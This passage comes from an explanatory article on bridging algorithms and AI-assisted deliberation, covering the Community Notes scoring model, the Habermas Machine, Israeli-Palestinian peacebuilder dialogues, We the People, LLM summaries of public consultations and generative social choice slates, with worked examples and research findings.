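The average participant cast about 130 votes, covering roughly 3% of the ideas, and each idea received about 250 votes on average. That is enough to identify popular ideas, but different people voted on different ideas. The organisers reported that 2,370 ideas had at least 80% agreement. List's supermajority result cannot show that these ideas are compatible, because there are far too many of them and each had a different set of voters. Residents also didn't have to choose between ideas or consider what they would cost.

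After the vote, AI tools helped summarise the ideas, and volunteers began turning them into recommendations for local government. That work involves choosing between ideas that need funding from the same limited budget. The votes help by showing which ideas would meet little resistance, but they do not show which ones residents would give up to pay for others.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes, a fact-checking feature of X (formerly Twitter), places people along a line rather than sorting them into separate groups as Polis does. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In 2025 Meta adopted the same open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

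The core model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

- *μ* is the global mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- *iᵤ* is the rater intercept, which is higher for generous raters.
- *iₙ* is the note intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for everything else.
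- *fᵤ* is the rater factor, the rater's position on the line, and *fₙ* is the note factor, the note's position on it. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates all the numbers together by finding the values that best fit the existing ratings. It does this without labels for who is on the left or the right.

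Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (*iᵤ* = 0), and raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the line. Ninety raters at +1 all call a note helpful, while ten raters at −1 rate it 0.2 on average, so its overall average is 0.92. The model matches the ratings from both sides when 0.3 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 1 and 0.3 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 0.2, which gives *iₙ* = 0.3 and *fₙ* = 0.4. Another note averages 0.8 from each side. Its overall average is lower than the first note's, but its intercept is higher, at 0.5, and its factor is zero.

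*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for display as an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Only the note with even support qualifies. Another thousand supporters at +1 would raise the other note's overall average but leave its intercept at 0.3. The intercept depends on the average opinion of the two sides, regardless of how many people from each side rate the note, so researchers read it as a measure of cross-group agreement. But because it is still an average, a note that got 1 from one side and 0.5 from the other would have an intercept of 0.45 and could qualify despite lukewarm support from the second side.

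The real model also penalises large values, five times more heavily for intercepts than for factors. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that this makes the model attribute ratings to people's viewpoints where possible. A note gets a high intercept only if viewpoints cannot account for its support.

### Notes that stall for lack of ratings

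The penalty on intercepts also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works roughly like adding nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note:

*iₙ* = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9)

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is the average of what remains of them after subtracting the effects of the global mean, generosity and viewpoint. A note with *r* = 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with *r* = 0.45 needs 72.

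Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 undisplayed notes that met every condition except the one on the intercept. Of these, 33.7% would have qualified with more ratings like those they already had. Many were unlikely to get them. Among the stalled notes at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

Small language communities are especially short of raters. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. The platform had published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%, so the shortage of ratings explains the gap.

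Waiting for more ratings protects against displaying a note because of a few lucky votes. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as it was for five notes that the platform had already displayed. On data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that the platform displayed. Laprevotte judged the quality of the notes using ratings from people to whom the platform had shown notes at random. These people called the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes the platform displayed. The rule would also make it easier for a few accounts to promote a note.

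### Agreement that does not last

The platform keeps recalculating a note's status as ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely.

The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note went on display. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, while those who had usually disagreed became more negative. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that the writer's usual opponents gave after display, the helpfulness scores of these notes rose sharply.

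They blame polarised or strategic rating for most of the disappearances, and cite earlier research showing that the algorithm usually selects accurate notes. But removing a note's opponents should raise its score whatever their reasons for opposing it. The first raters may also have been unusually sympathetic, in which case the early agreement partly reflected who happened to see the note first. The data cannot distinguish honest disagreement from coordinated voting. Either way, a bridging score based on early votes can change a lot as more people vote, so published consultation results should include how many people had voted and whether the ranking had stopped changing.

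### More than one kind of disagreement

A single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. People who share a position on the left–right scale may differ in how much they trust health agencies or the mainstream press. To test whether one line was enough, Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the Community Notes model, with two factors for each rater and note, to 212.9 million ratings.

Extra factors always help a model fit the data it has already seen, so the researchers tested its predictions on ratings they had held back. On a more recent set of ratings, adding another factor reduced the typical error by 6%, and adding one more after that made almost no difference. They also estimated raters' positions without using notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how people would rate notes on these subjects, so the extra factor does more than record which topics a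 rater cares about.

The main factor seems to be left–right politics. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the other factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. They did not measure trust directly, and part of this factor may reflect differences between regions or languages.

The platform rarely displays notes that divide people on this other factor. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, it had displayed 71.5% of those that split raters least on the other factor and 11.7% of those that split them most. Adding the factor to the model would not alone get these notes displayed, because their intercepts are low with or without it. The platform would also have to decide which divides raters must agree across. Requiring agreement across both would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it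 across either one would be more lenient.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Bridging scores have also helped people write joint demands during a war. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in online dialogues that Konya and colleagues ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three groups, because they worried that using only two, Israelis and Palestinians, would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel.

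Each group first held its own dialogue, where people named "red lines" that the other side must not cross. Israeli Jews said that the other side must not justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results, some worried that this red line would also rule out explaining why the attack had happened. The facilitators agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but that discussing its causes would not.

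About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They answered questions in writing and voted on one another's answers, and software predicted the votes they had not cast. The organisers selected answers with high max-min agreement. They also added answers that did well under the Community Notes model, because a wrong prediction for one small group could have excluded a promising answer. An LLM condensed the selected answers into a short list of statements, which Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked. Participants then voted on every statement on the list. The final percentages count only these votes, so prediction errors could have kept a good statement off the list but could not have inflated support for the statements on it.

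The dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 90% of every group, and five messages to people in the region, each supported by at least 84%. An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first among the demands, with at least 92% support in every group.

All these figures come from the organisers, who chose which results to publish. They did not release separate figures for each group because they feared that someone might use them to sow division. They also stress that the participants were self-selected peacebuilders and did not represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. The dialogue shows that people who already wanted peace could agree on specific demands during a war, when many had doubted that they could even hold a constructive conversation. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the algorithms did better than experienced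 mediators would have.

### Bland statements and the choice of groups

Konya and colleagues warn that opposed groups agree more easily on "anodyne" statements than on specific ones. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern in Community Notes, which had published 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7% of those about immigration. Nearly everyone opposes fraud, so a note about it has little disagreement to bridge.

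The earlier example of ten people considering assisted dying shows how this could affect a consultation. If Polis split them into a group of six secular members and a group of four religious members, and they voted for statements that matched their own views, the statement on pain relief would come first with a score of 0.73, followed by the exemption for doctors (0.52), the broad right to die (0.15) and the narrow law (0.02). Much of the blandness comes from the question rather than the formula. Nine of the ten could accept the narrow law as a common position, so it would have scored at least 0.58 and come first if the organiser had asked people to vote for statements they could accept.

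One of the peacebuilders' statements made a specific demand, for an end to the occupation and the expansion of settlements. It had the lowest max-min agreement of the ten, at 84%, while a more general call to condemn violence and promote human dignity had 93%. An organiser who published only the highest-scoring statements would tend to leave out the most demanding ones. It would be better to set a minimum level of support in every group and then choose the most specific statements that reached it. Konya and colleagues note that there is not yet a good automatic measure of specificity, so a person would have to judge it.

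The effect of how the groups are chosen is harder to avoid. Suppose the organiser instead divided the 150 people who voted on X and Y by age, into two groups of 75 with similar opinions. X would have 55 supporters in each group and score 0.53, while Y would have 46 in one and 47 in the other and score 0.38. X would now lead instead of Y, which led when the groups came from the voting map, even though no votes had changed.

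Even when software finds the groups, the choice of groups still depends on which statements people happened to submit. If most of the statements in a consultation on a city's future are about parking, Polis may divide drivers from cyclists and miss a deeper split over housing. A clustering algorithm can also find groups where no real ones exist. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, their model still divided the variation evenly between two factors, but it could no longer predict the ratings they had held back. An organiser could check Polis's groups in the same way, by hiding some votes and testing whether a person's group helps to predict them.

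Max-min agreement also gives every group the same power, whatever its size. This protected Palestinian citizens of Israel in the peacebuilders' dialogue, since no statement could score well without their agreement. But it would give the same power to any small faction that the organiser counted as a group, and adding a group can lower a statement's score but never raise it.

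## Common statements written by AI

Bridging algorithms can only rank the statements that people submit. In the assisted dying example, nine of the ten people could accept a narrow law, but it was nobody's own view, so perhaps nobody would have suggested it. An LLM can write such a compromise. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the founding experiments, on a system called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, although each result is based on far fewer.

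### How the Habermas Machine works

The system acts like a mediator who sees each party in private and then proposes terms. Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person has five minutes to write down an opinion and the reasons for it. The average length was 65 words.
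2. A language model drafts group statements from these opinions. A smaller model, trained on how earlier participants ranked statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
3. Four simulated elections, each among 16 drafts, produce four statements, and the members choose one of these by ranking them.
4. Each member writes a private critique of the chosen statement. The system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the predicted and real votes take place again.
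5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose a group has two supporters of assisted dying, two opponents and one undecided member, and the model has written three drafts. The vague draft calls for compassion towards the dying, the narrow one allows help to die in the last six months of life, and the broad one allows it for any terminally ill adult. The model predicts these rankings:

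| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters | broad | narrow | vague |
| Two opponents | vague | narrow | broad |
| One undecided | narrow | broad | vague |

The narrow draft beats each of the others by three votes to two. But suppose the undecided member wrote only a few hesitant words, and the model wrongly predicts that they would rank the vague draft first. The vague draft then wins with three of the five first places. Repeating the election with new drafts may not help, because the model could wrongly predict that member's ranking every time.

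In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues explain that the simulated election, which relies on predictions of members' rankings, did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. They suggest showing members these predictions so that they can correct mistakes.

### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of up to six. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members then compared a statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

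The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

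The machine's 12-point margin over amateurs is weak evidence of how it would compare with professional mediators, who can question people and notice what they leave out. The contest also tested only first attempts, because the mediators' groups had no round of critiques. Nobody heard expert evidence, and no decision depended on the outcome, so people lost nothing by endorsing a statement they might have resisted in a real negotiation. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on beating human mediators. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes, and no human could read a thousand opinions in that time.

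The critiques seem to have helped. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, group members chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people preferred it simply because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

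### Whether opinions converged

Participants also rated their agreement with a position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points (60% − 40%), and one that splits 4–1 scores 60 points (80% − 20%).

Average scores rose by about eight points. One person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one of the experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

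Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's paragraphs without seeing a group statement. But the effect may not require AI, because opinions converged similarly in groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

In 60% of rounds, people said their view had not changed. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. Some may have felt that the AI had put their existing view better than they had.

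### How much weight the minority received

A statement could win high approval by siding with the majority, so the researchers estimated how much each side had influenced the text. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For each question, they drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" and measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. They then found the weighted average of the members' opinions that best matched the statement's position.

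The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, which is what weighting everyone equally would give, since minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions sat at +1 and the minority's at −1, this change would move the statement from 0.42 (0.71 − 0.29) to 0.28 (0.64 − 0.36). Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statements appealed to the majority and drew criticism from the minority, and that the revisions then reflected this criticism.

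The measure is crude, and people's positions on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. A statement that dodges the question might also fall near the middle, and the method would then record it as generous to the minority. Although the text moved towards the minority, opinion more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

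### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most of the participants came from a crowd-sourcing website. For a better sample, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It found 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

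| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% | strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could have been due to chance. One of the weaker results in the table may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested nine questions and had not planned this analysis in advance. They found no link between slanted statements and the direction in which groups' views moved.

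On asylum, a minority view became a narrow majority view after a single session. Every group used the machine, so the assembly had no comparison group for measuring how much of the shift depended on it. The assembly also left out the witnesses and fact-finding that take up much of a normal citizens' assembly. Expert evidence might have moved opinion further, or in the opposite direction.

### Larger groups and later tests

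The groups in the experiments had at most five people. In their reassessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system designed to win endorsement from a much larger group might write short, bland statements.

The proposed solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 groups of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the statements of ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But this process could lose the view of a thinly spread minority. If one person in each group of ten holds a view that no group's statement mentions, the opinion of 100 people disappears at the first stage.

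Few later studies have tested the machine itself. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper, ran Habermas-style elections using small general-purpose models and between one and 50 drafts. One model scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50 on an automated measure where lower is better. No people rated the statements, so this is weak evidence about the original system, but it suggests that extra drafts help little unless the model can predict which ones people will prefer. Other researchers want to change the voting step, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a rule based on vetoes.

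The original system's language models are now old. In 2024 its specially trained version outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model that was given only instructions. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so special training may no longer give the same advantage.

### We the People

A much larger exercise in the United States also used statements drafted by AI. In September and October 2025, the Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, held We the People, an online conversation about freedom and equality. The institute worked with Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. According to Rasmussen's own account in Townhall, *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), 2,409 people took part, including at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. A recruitment firm selected them to reflect the population by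 sex, age, race and political affiliation, and paid them.

Participants answered questions in their own words over three rounds and responded to one another's views. They also voted on propositions that AI drafted from the conversation, as Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counted 1.6 million words and 2,700 hours of participation, or about 660 words and 67 minutes per person.

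Rasmussen presented the resulting declaration of 27 shared ideals in April 2026. Most of them had over 80% agreement, according to the project's website as quoted in Power 107's *AI polling*. One ideal defines freedom as the power to make your own choices and control your own life. Another describes equality as the same opportunity to succeed, with no guarantee of the same results.

A statement entered the declaration only if participants from at least two thirds of the districts backed it. A statement could meet this threshold with less than two-thirds support nationally. If a district approves a statement when at least three of its five participants do, and opinion is the same everywhere, a statement with 60% support nationally would win approval in about 68% of districts, just enough to pass. The rule ensures that support is geographically widespread, but it doesn't require most members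 of each party to agree, because most districts contain both Democrats and Republicans.

The Napolitan Institute reports that 94% of participants felt represented in the conversation. Jigsaw's chief executive said in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025) that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68%. That is a large change for an hour's conversation, but people might feel more heard after any conversation in which someone asks for their opinions and others respond.

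### Agreement on words and agreement on cases

When Rasmussen presented the declaration, a woman in the audience asked which sides the same people would take on gun control, immigration and the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which did not answer her question. The published ideals do not answer it either, because supporters and opponents of a gun law can both say that people should control their own lives.

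Other surveys show that agreement can shrink when the question becomes more demanding. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), 82% agreed that America was founded on freedom, equality and self-governance. Asked which mattered most, 61% chose freedom, 29% equality and 7% self-governance. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 86% of voters supported the country's founding principles, but only 31% thought that the country practised them well. The question about support listed several principles together, including equal treatment and the right to bear arms, so a yes does not show that a voter supports each one.

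Republicans and Democrats also disagree about how well the country meets the same ideals. National Collaborative's *Americans Remain Patriotic, but are Disappointed Their Nation Falls Short* reports that 54% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats thought America was living up to its ideals of freedom, fairness and equal opportunity. PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* found broad agreement that civic ideals were important to being truly American, but more disagreement about whether being Christian was.

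None of these surveys put the 27 ideals to the test, since none asked people to apply them to a particular law. Priorities and judgments about the country's performance can differ even when people understand an ideal in the same way. A direct test would give people a statement and a set of concrete cases, and ask whether the statement allows or forbids each one. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a measure that works this way. If everyone gives a definite answer and a share *x* says that a statement allows a case, the disagreement on that case is

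*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The ambiguity of the statement is the average of *d* over all the cases.

Suppose all ten people in the assisted dying example endorse the declaration's definition of freedom, and a terminally ill patient asks for help to die. If the six secular members think the definition supports the patient and the four religious members think it doesn't, *d* is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the definition has almost no agreed meaning in this case despite its unanimous support. Now suppose the narrow law is applied to a patient with four months to live and the approval of two doctors. All ten would presumably say that the law lets this patient get help, so *d* is 0. The law's meaning is clear, even though it matches nobody's own view.

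In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, contrary to what Dong and colleagues expected. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The finding is preliminary because the researchers used LLMs to write the cases and to stand in for the people judging them, and they checked the scores against human judgments in only one policy area.

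Three of the four researchers had also worked on the peacebuilders' dialogue, where they warned that opposed groups agree more easily on bland statements. The two findings are compatible because a bland statement can still be unambiguous. For example, almost everyone agrees that fraud is wrong and can recognise a clear case of it.

A high approval rating doesn't show that a statement is vague, or that people would apply it in the same way. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores the quality of a statement separately from its popularity. It gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a popular statement that deserves a low quality score. The organisers of We the People could go further by attaching two or three cases to each ideal and publishing how participants decided them. Agreement could remain high even with this added detail. At least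 84% of each group of peacebuilders supported a concrete political demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

### Objections and replies

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that people who interact only with a machine are deliberating. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), he argues that they may agree on wording without coming to understand one another. Arguments and emotional reactions take time, but they help people see what others value. He points out that the Habermas Machine experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more.

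After a weekend of face-to-face discussion in America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans felt about 14 points warmer towards each other. Nobody knows whether the Habermas Machine has a comparable effect, which is a serious gap. Tessler and colleagues reply that private mediation protects people from social pressure, and that an online process can include many people who would never get to attend in person. Participants also often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust may matter more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on a text, and that a proposal may fail in practice if the people behind it do not trust one another.

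*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes a related objection, that the system's design overvalues agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that even Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. It adds that people should be able to trace how a statement used their contributions and challenge the result. The organisers of the peacebuilders' dialogue took a step towards this by instructing their LLM to preserve participants' own wording.

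Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about. Common ground in this sense is what people accept for the purposes of discussion, whether or not they believe it. This is close to the idea of an accepted text. But participants in the original experiments ranked statements by how much they agreed with them, and those rankings were used to train the model that predicts people's votes. A system trained this way would tend to favour the statement on pain relief over the narrow law, as Polis would if people voted according to their own views. Asking participants during training what they could accept as a common position might produce a more useful system.

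*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues that LLMs are the wrong tool for settling conflicts between people's interests and values. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they can see how the count produced it. They can't see why a model wrote one compromise rather than another, and running it again might produce a different one. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that AI-written statements win approval partly because little is at stake, and that some may be "vague enough to obscure disagreement". They see more promise in using LLMs outside formal decisions, for example to help citizens find and understand information.

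This objection applies only in part to the Habermas Machine, because group members vote on the last few statements themselves and its developers intend its output as a proposal. But members cannot vote for a draft that the simulated election has removed. An organiser could let them add their own amendments before the final vote, so that the model's choices limit them less.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of proposals. They are probably right about assisted dying, since campaigners and legislators have already drafted many versions of a law. The case for AI drafting is stronger in a school board or neighbourhood association, where nobody may have the time or skill to write a compromise. Tessler and colleagues consider such bodies among the most practical places to start.

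*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, approval ratings from those who take part will overstate how acceptable the AI-written statements would be to everyone else.

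## Summaries and slates that keep disagreement visible

A single group statement leaves out whatever the group could not agree on. A health ministry that wants to know how opinion is divided on assisted dying needs a different kind of text. The easiest way to get one is to ask an LLM to summarize thousands of comments.

### Testing summaries on the people they describe

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing such summaries. They asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then gave their own opinion and rated a summary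 from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Researchers often save money by having an LLM do the rating. When Zhu and colleagues tried this with off-the-shelf models, the correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.4. They then trained a much smaller model on 80% of the human ratings. On the remaining ratings, its overall correlation was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in human ratings, so a single score from this model is unreliable. Averages over thousands of scores are steadier.

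They used the trained judge to compare 18 LLMs: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o Mini, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4, two versions of DeepSeek and eight sizes of Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken the best of these. GPT-5 Mini came first and the smallest Qwen3 last, with averages equivalent to about 4.0 and 3.4 on the five-point scale. Summaries improved as the models were given more opinions, from 10 to about 100, but did not improve further with up to 300.

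To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 more answers on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 on the judge's scale, or about 0.6 points out of five, for the question on tariffs. It was about 0.02, or 0.2 points, for the question on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions on all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 between randomly chosen groups. The gap varied little between models (0.031 to 0.040), so a more capable model may not close it.

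The trained judge predicted these gaps, and its predictions may be less accurate for unusual opinions. Some gap is reasonable, because a short summary should give more room to common views than to rare ones. The figures don't show whether a typical minority opinion got too brief a mention or none.

The evidence that comment order biases LLM summaries is weaker than some papers suggest. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. Yet their abstract includes this bias among the risks of LLM summaries, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites their work for such an effect.

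### Canada's consultation on AI

In 2025 the Canadian government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people for its national AI strategy. It processed them with several LLMs, and staff reviewed the work. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared about 2,500 responses on education and 2,750 on trust with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. It defined a response's coverage as its similarity in meaning, estimated by software, to the closest sentence in the summary.

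Average coverage was 9% lower on education and 8% lower on trust than it would have been with six randomly drawn responses as the summary. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since members of the public write more like each other than like a government report. Mahajan also classifies 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as effectively excluded, meaning that their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. Those totals are not informative, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below the average.

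The share of people below the line varied widely between groups. On trust, 88% of a group of 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight fell below it. On education, 79% of a group of 173 who criticised the way schools adopt technology fell below it, but nobody in a group of 335 who wrote about skills for the workforce did. Criticism alone does not explain the difference, because fewer than 1% of another group of sceptics about AI in education fell below the line, while half of a group asking for transparency and regulation did. Short responses also had lower coverage.

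Some views appeared in a milder form. The education summary reported an emphasis on critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the participants whose responses best matched that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI. A similarity score can miss a change like this. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a summary can be close in meaning to its sources and still suppress minority views.

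Methods without LLMs can be just as lopsided. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes an older algorithm that picked ten statements to summarise residents' ideas for a city. Five were about planning and the environment, the subject of 16% of the ideas, and none were about infrastructure and transit, the subject of 21%. Neither this algorithm nor an ordinary request for a summary specifies how much space each group should get.

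### A slate with a rule for who gets a place

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that produces a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion and may contradict one another. An LLM writes new statements for the slate, whereas Polis can build a representative list only from statements that participants submit.

The method uses an LLM for two tasks, which Fish and colleagues call queries:

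- A discriminative query, DISC(*i*, *α*), predicts *uᵢ*(*α*), the rating that person *i* would give statement *α*.
- A generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), writes the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within a group *S* is as high as possible. If *r* is the size of the group, the statement has to suit even its least satisfied member. If *r* is 1, it only has to suit one person.

Suppose *n* people need a slate of *k* statements, and *n*/*k* is a whole number. The procedure is greedy, which means that it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

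1. Write the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and match it to the *n*/*k* people who would rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

If the LLM performs both tasks perfectly, the slate will have a property called balanced justified representation. Formally, there is a way to match each person *i* to a statement *ω*(*i*) on the slate, with *n*/*k* people per statement, such that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* satisfy all three of these conditions:

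- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *uᵢ*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *uᵢ*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

A slate fails this condition if everyone in a group large enough to deserve a statement rates some missing statement at or above a given level, but rates the statement matched to them below that level. The missing statement can be anything someone could write, so an organiser cannot meet the condition by keeping good options off a list.

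### A hundred people and five statements

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who agree closely enough are entitled to one of the statements. Suppose people rate three positions on assisted dying from 0 to 6 by how well each captures their view and, for simplicity, that the LLM can write only these three.

| Number of people | Broad right | Narrow law | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
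| 20 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A slate with four versions of the broad right and one of the narrow law would fail because the 20 opponents of assisted dying would all rate the ban at 6 but nothing on the slate above 2. The greedy procedure instead produces three statements for the broad right, one for the narrow law and one for the ban, and matches everyone to a statement they rate at 6.

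A proof by contradiction shows that the procedure works in general. Suppose 20 people would all rate a missing statement at 5 or more, but all ended up with statements they rate below 5. All 20 were still available at the start of the round in which the procedure first set one of them aside, so the LLM could have written the missing statement, whose 20th highest rating was at least 5. The statement it did write must have had a 20th highest rating at least as high, so everyone matched to it rated it at 5 or more. This includes the person from the group who was set aside in that round, which contradicts the assumption.

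A minority just below the cut-off can lose its statement. If one opponent of assisted dying switches to the narrow law, 19 opponents remain. The first four rounds produce three statements for the broad right and one for the narrow law, leaving the 19 opponents and one supporter of the narrow law. The last statement is the one with the highest minimum rating among these 20. The supporter gives the ban a 1, while the opponents give the narrow law a 2, so the procedure produces a second statement for the narrow law. The opponents, nearly a fifth of the population, get a statement that barely reflects their views, and the slate still passes the test. A slate of ten statements would have guaranteed a place to any united group of ten, so the length of the slate determines how large a minority must be to be guaranteed a statement.

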